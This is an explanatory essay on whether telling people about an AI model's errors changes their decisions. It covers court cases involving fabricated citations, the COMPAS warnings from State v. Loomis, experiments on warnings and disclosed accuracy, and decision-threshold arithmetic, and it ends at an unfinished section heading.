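# Whether disclosing an AI model's error changes the decisions people make

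## What is disclosed, to whom, and what counts as a changed decision

Developers, employers and public bodies often tell people that an artificial intelligence (AI) model makes errors, and expect them to decide differently. A disclosure is any information about a model's error that reaches someone who uses, tunes, sells or releases the model. Researchers have tested the effects of disclosure in controlled experiments. Records from courts, hospitals, police forces, child-welfare agencies and AI companies also show that people sometimes carried on as before once they knew of a flaw.

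In 2026, a lawyer in Louisiana kept relying on an AI model after learning that it had made errors. He had used Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, to write a brief in a personal injury case, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that the brief had misrepresented or that did not appear in the rulings. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge, who was puzzled that anyone could have "blindly and solely trusted Claude to remedy the brief" after such a warning.

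After hearing what the clerk had found, the lawyer had the quotations redone but kept filing the model's text without reading it. The discovery gave him reason to change that second decision. To judge whether a disclosure had an effect, we need to know what it revealed and which decision it was relevant to.

### Kinds of disclosure

The least specific disclosure is a general warning that a model can err, with no information about how often or on what. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used the warning quoted in its title as the baseline in an experiment on health questions, because commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini show similar warnings.

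An error rate is the share of a model's outputs that are wrong over a stated set of cases. The choice of cases can matter as much as the rate itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on showing a model's limits to lay users, cites pooled evidence that skin-cancer classifiers match or beat non-expert clinicians on curated test sets, but that their performance varies substantially across datasets and settings. An error rate from a curated test is therefore a rather weak guide to how often a classifier will be wrong about a particular clinic's patients.

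A failure pattern is an identifiable kind of case that a model gets wrong unusually often, such as quotations from court rulings or scans from one make of machine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by the cue that participants received. Some cues apply to a single output, such as words that express uncertainty. Others describe how accurate the model is in a given context, and the paper includes descriptions of failure patterns in this second group.

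The clerk in Louisiana disclosed particular wrong outputs. This is the most concrete kind of disclosure, but its implications for other outputs are the least clear. A user who believed the model reliable should learn a good deal from seeing one error, but a user who already knows that one output in ten is wrong learns almost nothing from another unless it points to a pattern. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief with false citations in June 2025. The court ordered him to explain them, and his reply contained another false citation. He then submitted a further brief that cited one more nonexistent case. The court eventually counted 14 invented cases among the 60 in his first brief, an error rate of 23%.

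Users see these disclosures in introductory instructions or on the screen while they decide. Developers also write "model cards" for organisations that build on their models. A model card is a standard document that sets out what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. But Zhou and colleagues cite a count in which only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

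### Three levels of decision

A case decision concerns one person or item, such as bail for one defendant or a biopsy for one patient. The decision-maker usually sees the model's output and may follow or override its recommendation.

A decision parameter is a setting that governs decisions in many cases. The usual example is the score above which a system raises an alert, such as the similarity score at which police facial recognition software reports a match. In some systems, nobody chose this number deliberately. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that a two-way classifier predicts "yes" at a probability of 0.5 by default, and that this threshold is most likely not the best one for the task. The user can change it without retraining the model.

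A release decision is the choice to launch, withhold, restrict or withdraw a model. Few people can make it, and most of them work for the developer or the organisation that bought the system. Making a release decision or changing a parameter requires authority to act, which is the recognised power to make the change, as distinct from reporting a problem or advising on it.

Decisions about individual outputs and decisions about a system's settings affect each other, so a study of only one can mislead. If a hospital raises its alert threshold after learning of too many false alarms, its doctors may still accept alerts at the same rate, and an observer who counted only overrides would conclude that the disclosure had no effect. In principle, careful users could also override bad outputs one at a time for years while nobody changes the setting that produces them.

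### When a disclosure should change a decision

Suppose a model flags cases that may involve some condition, such as a disease or fraud. A false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged case without the condition. A false negative, or miss, is an unflagged case with the condition. The model's sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag.

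Let p be the probability that the condition is present, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the action is wasted or harmful if the condition is absent. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If they do, each C stands for the extra cost of the wrong choice over the right one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave machine learning the general form of this rule, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Pauker and Kassirer described the idea in medicine in 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls their version the therapeutic threshold, which is the probability of disease at which a clinician with no further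 tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. Thresholds differ widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

A threshold turns a degree of belief into a choice between acting and not acting, a point that *Rational decision making in medicine* makes about clinical evidence in general. A person's belief can therefore change a lot without crossing the threshold. Suppose a condition has a prevalence of 20%, and a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a stated specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 cases, 200 have the condition, and the model flags 180 of them along with 80 of the 800 cases without it. The probability that a flagged case has the condition is then 180/260,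 or 0.69. If someone discloses that the specificity is actually 70%, the expected number of false alarms rises to 240, and the probability falls to 180/420, or 0.43.

| Per 1,000 cases | Stated specificity 90% | Disclosed specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 80 | 240 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 |
| Probability that a flagged case is real | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Equal costs (threshold 0.5) | act | do not act |
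| A miss costs four times a false alarm (threshold 0.2) | act | act |
| A false alarm costs four times a miss (threshold 0.8) | do not act | do not act |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the disclosure should reverse the decision on every flagged case. If a miss is four times as bad, the user should keep acting on flags, and an experimenter would be wrong to score this as a failure to respond. That ratio is realistic. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* notes that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The table's last row uses an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021) in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. A user who weighs the errors that way should not have acted on the flags even before the disclosure.

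Whether the decision should change also depends on the size of the error. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, the decision reverses only when the specificity is below 77.5%. If the user learns that the model raises twice as many false alarms as stated (a specificity of 80%), a flagged case is real with probability 0.53, so the user should still act.

Disclosing a failure pattern can be more useful than disclosing an error rate. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the 70% is an average over two equally large groups with the same prevalence, and that specificity is 90% in the first group and 50% in the second. A flag is real with probability 0.69 in the first group, as originally stated, and 0.31 in the second. Someone who considers acting on a false flag as bad as ignoring a real one should ignore every flag if they know only the average. If they know the pattern, they should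 act on the 130 flags per 1,000 cases that come from the first group and ignore the 290 from the second.

The right response to a disclosure may also differ between decisions about single cases and decisions about the model as a whole. Decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a medical test is worth using, calculates net benefit. This is the share of all cases that are correct flags, minus the share that are false alarms weighted by p_t / (1 − p_t), where p_t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the disclosure lowers the model's net benefit from 0.16 to 0.12. Using the model is still much better than acting on nobody, and no decision on a flagged case should change. But a hospital that could have bought a rival model with a net benefit of 0.14 should now switch. At a threshold of 0.5, the net benefit falls from 0.10 to −0.06, which is worse than acting on nobody, so the hospital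 should stop using the current flags or require a higher score for a flag.

The rule is harder to apply outside a worked example, partly because p has to be a true probability. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that the standard methods set the threshold as if the model were perfectly calibrated, which is unlikely. In a perfectly calibrated model, 30% of the cases scored at 0.3 turn out to have the condition. If a disclosure concerns calibration, the cut-off on the model's score ought to move even though nobody's view of the costs has changed.

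The other difficulty is that an observer seldom knows how bad a person considers each kind of error. A doctor who still acts on flags that have a 0.43 probability of being right is consistent if she thinks a miss is at least a third worse than a false alarm, which is a reasonable view. Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying participants according to a fixed scoring rule. In a documented court or hospital case, where no such rule applies, an unchanged decision is weaker evidence that somebody ignored what they knew.

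### What experiments measure

The most direct measure of belief is an estimated probability. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked participants to judge whether statements were true and showed them a model's probability beside each one. Participants entered their own probability on a slider, and the experimenters counted anything above 0.5 as a verdict of "true". Recording the probability reveals changes in belief that the verdict alone would miss. A participant who moves from 0.69 to 0.55 has taken in the new information but reached the same verdict, while one who stays at 0.69 has not taken it in.

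Probabilities also help to explain why people depart from a model. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the model was confident, participants were right less often than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues traced this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information; on average, participants gave the model's assessment about the weight it deserved. On a task like this, people who already give a model too little weight relative to their own judgement would probably do worse after a warning that made them discount it further.

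Confidence is a separate measure, and it can mean at least two things. Some experimenters ask how sure participants are of an answer, while Zhou and colleagues asked how confident participants were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Neither rating shows whether the answer or the choice was good.

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the model's output. Its simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the percentage of decisions that match the model's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported this measure. They object that it does not show whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A useful experiment reports the two separately, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance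 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research often does so.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person's first answer always differs from the model's. The model is right in 80 cases and the person in 20. Before any disclosure, the person follows the model every time. Afterward, the person keeps their first answer in 20 cases, which might be a random selection or exactly the 20 the model got wrong.

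| | Before disclosure | Keeps own answer in 20 random cases | Keeps own answer where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows wrong advice | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rejects correct advice | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 68 | 100 |

Agreement falls by the same amount in both columns on the right, and over-reliance also falls in both. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would count both as successes, even though random doubt made the decisions worse.

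An experimenter needs both the person's first answer and their last to fill in such a table, so 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had participants decide once alone and again after seeing the model's advice. Having both answers allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to the model's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. These are 80% and 20% in the random column, and both are 100% in the last column.

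Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of over-reliance is faulty. A reasonable person who acts on flags that are real 69% of the time will be wrong 31% of the time, and the usual definition counts all of those errors as over-reliance, even though the person chose well given the information available. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own, and over-reliance as a level higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

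They also split the shortfall from that ideal into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the 100 cases above contained enough information to tell the model's errors from its correct answers, the person's whole shortfall before the disclosure (20 answers) would be reliance loss. If the person then doubted the model at random and followed it 80% of the time, the reliance level would be ideal and the whole shortfall (now 32 answers) would be discrimination loss. A general warning could plausibly have this effect, since it gives people a reason to follow the model less but doesn't help them choose when.

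Final accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out correct, is the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. It comes closer than agreement to what matters, but it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. In the earlier example, a user who acted on every flag from the model with 70% specificity would be right in 74% of cases, and one who never acted would be right in 80%. But if a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, never acting does two and a half times as much harm as acting on every flag. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring decisions by their payoff.

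Many studies of disclosure measure little besides trust, which is an attitude, not a decision. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or cards that explained particular risks with examples. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.73 among those who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who did not. Confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not differ significantly (3.85 against 3.97). Everyone read the same five prepared conversations and nobody had to accept or reject advice, so the experiment is good evidence that explaining risks lowers trust, but it did not test whether doing so changes decisions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers with 52 respondents, also relied on self-reported ratings, and lists verification behaviour and decision-based tasks among the measures future studies should use.

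Raees and Papangelis give reasons to expect a mismatch between trust and behaviour. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they distrust. Even when people follow a model less because they trust it less, trust ratings don't show whether they are rejecting its errors or its correct answers. Someone who doubts the model at random and gets 68 answers right might report the same drop in trust as someone who catches every error and gets 100 right.

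## General warnings and stated error rates

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, provided that written warnings came with the scores. The case was *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had challenged his sentence because the judge had looked at his COMPAS scores before passing it. The court held that a score may inform a sentence but may not determine it, and that a presentence report containing one must caution the judge that:

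- the developer treats its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how COMPAS weighs different factors;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
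- the developer designed it to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

None of the five cautions gives an error rate. *Machine assisted decision making*, an experiment on bail, cites earlier work in which COMPAS predicted correctly in slightly more than 65% of cases. A judge who read only the cautions would have reason to be less sure of a score but could not work out how much less.

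The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes the court for treating judges' discretion to override COMPAS as the safeguard against its errors and biases, with little evidence that this safeguard works. The court also did not indicate that anyone had tested whether the cautions change judges' decisions.

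### The Wisconsin warnings in experiments

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, ran such a test on 878 Americans with jury experience rather than on judges. They used 50 past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended. In the main version, participants decided each case alone and then saw the machine's prediction. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the same title, the court's warnings affected participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

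People's probability estimates can change without changing their bail decisions, because a revised estimate may not cross the threshold at which they would refuse bail. But across 878 people and 50 cases, some estimates must have been close to the threshold, so a sizeable shift should have reversed at least a few decisions. Perhaps the shifts were small, the reversals cancelled out, or participants did not base their bail decisions on their estimates.

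Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the set-up to see whether anything would change the decision. They rewrote the warnings in accessible language, in case the legal phrasing had put people off, and told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. The results stayed essentially the same. They also dropped the initial unaided decision, in case people were sticking to their first answer, but the warnings still did not affect bail decisions. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not change this either, whether the machine predicted crime in general or violent crime in particular.

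Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect. When the experimenters added strong graphical warnings, the effect became significant at the conventional level, and participants followed the advice less often. However, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. This is one positive result among many variants, so it deserves some caution, but designers of warnings should worry most about this outcome, in which people under-rely on good advice with no compensating gain.

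Another COMPAS experiment used only the caution about minority offenders. The experimenters recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and split them into three groups of 75. Everyone judged the same 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, using a short description of each one's age, race, sex, charge and criminal record. One group saw only the description, another also saw the COMPAS score, and the third saw both, with the caution printed below the score. Participants earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if they got more than 65% of their predictions right.

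People who saw only the description were right in 54.2% of cases. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right in 51.0%, and those who saw the score and the caution were right in 53.5%. None of the reported differences was significant. COMPAS was right in 65.0% of cases. When the experimenters asked how people had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure of this caution's effect. People who saw the COMPAS scores did no better than people who didn't, so they can hardly have been copying them, and the caution had little reliance to reduce. The caution was also about race, so a participant might have discounted high scores only for Black defendants and lost as many correct answers as they gained.

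The figures help to explain how an effective warning can do harm. Take 100 cases in which COMPAS is right 65 times and a person 54 times. When the two disagree, COMPAS is right 11 more times than the person, however their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, they disagree in about 49 cases, and COMPAS is right in 30 of them. A warning that persuades the person to trust their own judgement in all 49 therefore loses 30 correct answers and gains 19.

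The unchanged bail decisions are not clearly a failure. If only accuracy matters, someone who would be right 54% of the time alone has no reason to follow the machine less after learning that it is right 65% of the time. But a judge might reasonably give less weight to a secret or racially skewed score for the sake of fairness, even if that meant fewer correct predictions, and neither experiment was set up to detect this.

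### Warnings on a task people can do alone

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) chose a task on which people do better by ignoring the AI. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. In an earlier study with this sort of task, people working alone misclassified 0% to 6% of samples.

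Participants first classified 60 samples, each labelled "positive" or "negative" by a simulated AI. The AI mislabelled all ten samples of one kind, which had a narrow majority of one colour, and got everything else right, so its error rate was 16.7%. The experimenters then told participants that the AI was off and gave them 25 more samples, including five of the kind it had mislabelled. Repeating the AI's error while the AI was on is over-reliance, but still making that error after it was off suggests that the person has picked up the AI's bias.

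In Experiment 1, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. Experiments 2 and 3 instead used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased.

| Experiment | Group | People | Repeated the error, AI on | Repeated the error, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
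| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The percentages are average error rates on the kind of sample that the AI mislabelled. The Experiment 2 percentages average two versions of the task, one in which the AI's errors were false positives and one in which they were false negatives.

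Experiment 1 used 175 university students, with an average age of 18.5. The paper's abstract reports that emphasising the risk of error, more than accuracy, made people less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The averages run in that direction, but the statistical tests give little support to the claim about wording. Vicente and Matute divided the biased samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group without a figure only in the second block (p = 0.022, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the message had no effect). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997) or the group without a figure.

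In half the instructions, a dark majority meant disease, and in the other half, a light majority did. This arbitrary choice affected errors more clearly than the messages did. Once the analysis accounted for it, the three groups no longer differed significantly over the whole period with the AI on (p = 0.068). The experiment is some evidence that giving people an error rate makes them more careful, but it doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

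Earlier studies of wording also disagree. Vicente and Matute cite 2005 work by Lacson and colleagues, in which people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether they read "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". They also cite Kim and Song, who found that people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions when they received a figure in either form, and that the form made no difference.

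Experiment 2, with 198 participants recruited through the research site Prolific, gives the best evidence for general warnings. The warned group repeated the AI's error significantly less often (p = 0.005), and this gap did not change detectably after the AI was turned off. The gap looked larger when the AI's errors were false positives (15% against 35%) than when they were false negatives (19% against 24%), but this difference was not significant. The warning also seemed to make people more alert, as 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, against 82% of the others.

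In Experiment 3, which repeated the test with 243 new participants, the warning's benefit almost disappeared while participants had the AI's help. Warned participants repeated the AI's error on 32% of the biased samples, and unwarned participants on 35%. A third group, which read the same warning but never had the AI's help, got only 4% of those samples wrong, so warned people did far worse with the AI than without it.

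Vicente and Matute nonetheless conclude from Experiment 3 that the warning protected people after the AI was switched off, because the warned group (15% errors) no longer differed significantly from the group that had never had the AI (6%), whereas the unwarned group (24%) still did. This argument is weak because the relevant comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant. The warned group did make fewer errors on average, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

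Experiments 2 and 3 used the same message and nearly the same procedure, so it is reasonable to combine them. When the results are weighted by group size, warned participants repeated the AI's error on about 24% of biased samples while the AI was on, and unwarned participants on about 32%. This suggests that the warning prevented roughly a quarter of these errors, but the two experiments' results differ so much that the true figure could easily be close to zero or nearly a half.

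The warnings did not have the drawback that Engel and Grgić-Hlača found. In Experiment 1, participants who knew the error rate did no worse than the others on samples that the AI had labelled correctly. But this is only mildly reassuring, because participants who distrusted a correct label could count the cells on the screen. A juror has no comparable way to check a risk score.

### When a stated accuracy changed the decision

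Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found a much clearer effect from disclosing an error rate. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants earned money for picking the real one, and a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

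The experimenters had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, guess the answer for 132 transcripts, and it was right on 56% of them. They used its correct and incorrect guesses to assemble three artificial advisers, which were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts each participant saw. Each participant guessed all five answers, then saw the adviser's guesses one at a time and could keep their own answer or switch. Only some participants knew how accurate the adviser was.

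People who did not know that their adviser was 20% accurate followed it often enough to finish significantly below their own unaided performance. Disclosing its accuracy reduced their reliance on it and eliminated the loss. Disclosure also reduced reliance on the adviser with 40% accuracy, although neither the informed nor the uninformed group's final performance differed significantly from its unaided performance. The adviser with 60% accuracy improved people's answers, and they relied on it to a similar extent, whether or not they knew its accuracy.

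The advisers came with different transcripts, and people working alone did worse on those assigned to the 20% adviser, so comparisons between advisers are slightly confounded. The important comparison, between people who saw the same transcripts with and without the disclosure, does not have this problem.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and attribute the excessive reliance on poor advisers entirely to the gap between expected and actual accuracy. The 60% adviser was about as accurate as participants had expected, so disclosing its accuracy gave them no new information. This could also explain why the bail decisions did not change, if participants already assumed that crime predictions are unreliable.

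The disclosure that the adviser was 20% accurate was also unusually easy to act on. On a three-way choice, that is worse than random guessing, so the sensible response is to stop switching to the adviser's answers. The right response to a disclosed accuracy of 65% on a yes-or-no question is less obvious, because it depends on how accurate the user is.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested disclosure when people could switch to another AI system instead of relying on themselves. Participants worked through three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds each. In every round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. The experimenters varied the share of poor systems and what participants could see about each system. Some participants saw no information, and others saw each system's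 accuracy score. One group, whose pool contained a high share of poor systems, also saw a data-quality score for each system, which indicated how well it would generalise.

Without any information, participants delegated too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing the accuracy scores led them to avoid poor systems at high rates but did not change how often they delegated. When poor systems made up a small or medium share of the pool, showing the scores improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when most systems were poor.

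Even with full information, people did not make the best decision. Participants who saw both scores could identify systems that were right 90% of the time, but they delegated only about 58% of their predictions to those systems. Erlei and colleagues estimate that participants lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

### Why warned people carry on

The estimates in Experiment 1 of the tissue study count against the possible explanation that people misunderstand percentages. At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. The group given no figure made the most accurate estimate, 22.3%, but repeated the AI's error most often. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27.3% and the "80% correct" group 35%.

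Both groups that had read a figure thought the AI was less accurate than it was, which should have made them follow it less. Overestimating its accuracy therefore cannot explain why they still repeated some of its errors. The "80% correct" group's estimates also varied much more than the others', and a few people may have confused the two percentages and entered 80, which would have raised the average. In Experiment 3, warned and unwarned participants who had noticed errors estimated almost the same error rate, 20% and 19.3%, and both groups kept repeating the error. They had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong but seem to have lacked a reliable sense of when, which is a reason to disclose failure patterns as well as overall rates.

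Among unwarned participants in Experiment 3, the mean error rate on biased samples was 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. That spread is very wide for a percentage, and it implies that some people copied the AI almost every time while many others almost never did. A warning could therefore have worked well for a minority who were copying without looking and made no difference to anyone else, and an average would not show this.

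Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. A follow-up to the test of the caution about minority offenders used the same 40 defendants but altered their COMPAS scores. One group saw scores three points too low and another three points too high, on a scale that ended at 10. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96, so a wrong score can pull people's estimates toward it.

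It is less clear that anchoring makes warnings ineffective. The experimenters did not combine the altered scores with the caution, so they did not test whether the caution would have weakened the anchoring. Anchoring should also keep people's estimates from changing, but the warnings in the bail experiment changed estimates without changing decisions. Anchoring might explain why a disclosure has too small an effect on belief, but not why a change in belief doesn't change the decision.

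Overconfidence in one's own judgement fits that result better. Agarwal and colleagues detected it by comparing the probabilities that fact-checkers gave with and without seeing a model's assessment. At least 7.7% of the fact-checkers' wrong answers came from badly combining their own evidence with the model's.

A made-up example shows how this can weaken the effect of a disclosure. A model rates a statement 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1. A fact-checker has independent evidence that favours "false" by 2 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, 4 × 1/2, which gives 2 to 1 in favour of "true", or a probability of 0.67. A fact-checker who overrates that evidence at 8 to 1 gets 4 × 1/8, which is odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33, and answers "false".

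Both fact-checkers then learn that statements the model rates at 80% are true only 70% of the time. The first fact-checker's probability falls to 0.54 and the second's to 0.23, but neither changes their answer. The overconfident one had already rejected the model's verdict, so learning that the model is less reliable doesn't affect the decision. They would need to hear about their own error rate to change it.

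Overconfidence would also explain the participants who refused to delegate to systems with 90% accuracy, though Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion as another possible reason. But overconfidence cannot explain the tissue experiments, where people had excellent evidence and followed a wrong label instead. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own view, even on easy tasks, to avoid conflict and blame for a mistake made after overruling it.

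Finally, people may keep relying on a model after learning of its errors because they have no better alternative. This fits most of the results. Participants in the bail experiment could replace the machine's prediction only with their own, which was probably less accurate, and disclosure did not change their decisions. People with a very poor lie-detection adviser did better without it, and disclosure led them to rely on it less. In the AI market, people could easily switch to a better system, and they did. Disclosure helped less there as good alternatives became scarcer, which is what one would expect if this explanation is right.

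Experiment 3 of the tissue study fits least well. Participants' own judgement was a much better guide than the AI's label, yet the warning hardly helped them while the label was visible. They may not have realised how accurate they were. The AI's errors were all on samples with a narrow majority, where participants were most likely to doubt themselves, and the warning included no information about their own accuracy. If so, a useful disclosure would compare the model with the person's realistic alternative, for example by stating that people working alone get 96% of these samples right.

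### Judges and doctors

None of these experiments involved judges deciding real cases, and there are reasons to expect the results for judges to differ in both directions. A warning that reduces reliance on a model does harm only if the user is less accurate than the model. A judge has a hearing, lawyers' arguments and a fuller file, while the online participants read only a paragraph. If this makes a particular judge more accurate than COMPAS, a warning that led her to override it more often would improve her decisions, unlike in the bail experiment, where the warning was counterproductive.

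However, the scores do seem to influence judges. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examines how judges respond to explanations of another pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. Several judges reported deferring to the tool in some circumstances. Even those who claimed to focus on the details of the case said they looked at the scores before deciding and often deferred to them. The study also cites experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them. This casts some doubt on assurances, such as the one in *Loomis*, that a judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

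Anchoring probably carries over to the courtroom. In an experiment published in 2006, judges threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. But a judge in Wisconsin may read the same five cautions in hundreds of reports, whereas a participant in the tissue experiments read a warning once and finished about 15 minutes later. If people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, the experiments overstate its effect in court.

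The tissue experiments are an even weaker guide to medicine, despite their medical setting. The participants were students and online recruits, the disease was fictitious, and missing it harmed nobody. Vicente and Matute found no significant effect of whether the AI produced false alarms or misses, but they note that real physicians typically give the two errors different weight. Those weights affect when doctors act, so doctors might well respond to a warning about misses and ignore one about false alarms, or the reverse. Wording could matter too, since physicians are more likely to choose surgery when they read about survival rates than about death rates.

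Evidence on how doctors use AI advice is mixed. Erlei and colleagues describe one study in which endoscopists rationally combined an AI's advice with their own judgement, and another in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's prediction was certain but failed to update properly when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues note that this earlier work, unlike their own, attributed people's neglect of the model to too little confidence in the AI. A warning about the AI's errors would probably make radiologists who neglect it for that reason neglect it more.

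## Telling people which cases or outputs are wrong

Participants in the tissue experiments seemed not to know when to doubt the model. People can learn this from a model's failure pattern, and an invented example shows how much that can help.

Suppose a person judges 1,000 cases with a model's help. The model is right on 95% of 900 ordinary cases but only 30% of the other 100, which I'll call flawed cases. The person alone would be right on 80% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the flawed ones.

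| What the person does | Correct, ordinary cases | Correct, flawed cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 720 | 70 | 790 |
| Follows the model every time | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Rejects the model on half the flawed cases | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Rejects the model on every flawed case | 855 | 70 | 925 |

The model gets 115 of 1,000 cases wrong (11.5%), and the person gets 210 wrong (21%). Someone who learns only the model's error rate has no reason to stop following it, because deciding alone would add 95 errors. Learning which kinds of cases the model gets wrong would let them avoid up to 40 of its 115 errors.

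The person can gain from the pattern without recognising flawed cases perfectly. Rejecting the model on a flawed case raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, and rejecting it on an ordinary case lowers the chance by 15. By the threshold rule for acting on a flag, rejecting the model improves accuracy on average if the probability that a case is flawed is above 27% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40)). Even a crude description, such as "often wrong about older patients", is therefore worth following if at least three in ten older patients are flawed cases. Similarly, if more than 27% of an organisation's cases are flawed and its staff cannot tell which, they would do better without the model.

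The example assumes that people who reject the model's answer judge the case as well as they would have without seeing it. It also assumes that learning about the flawed cases does not change how people use the model on ordinary cases.

### Describing where a model fails

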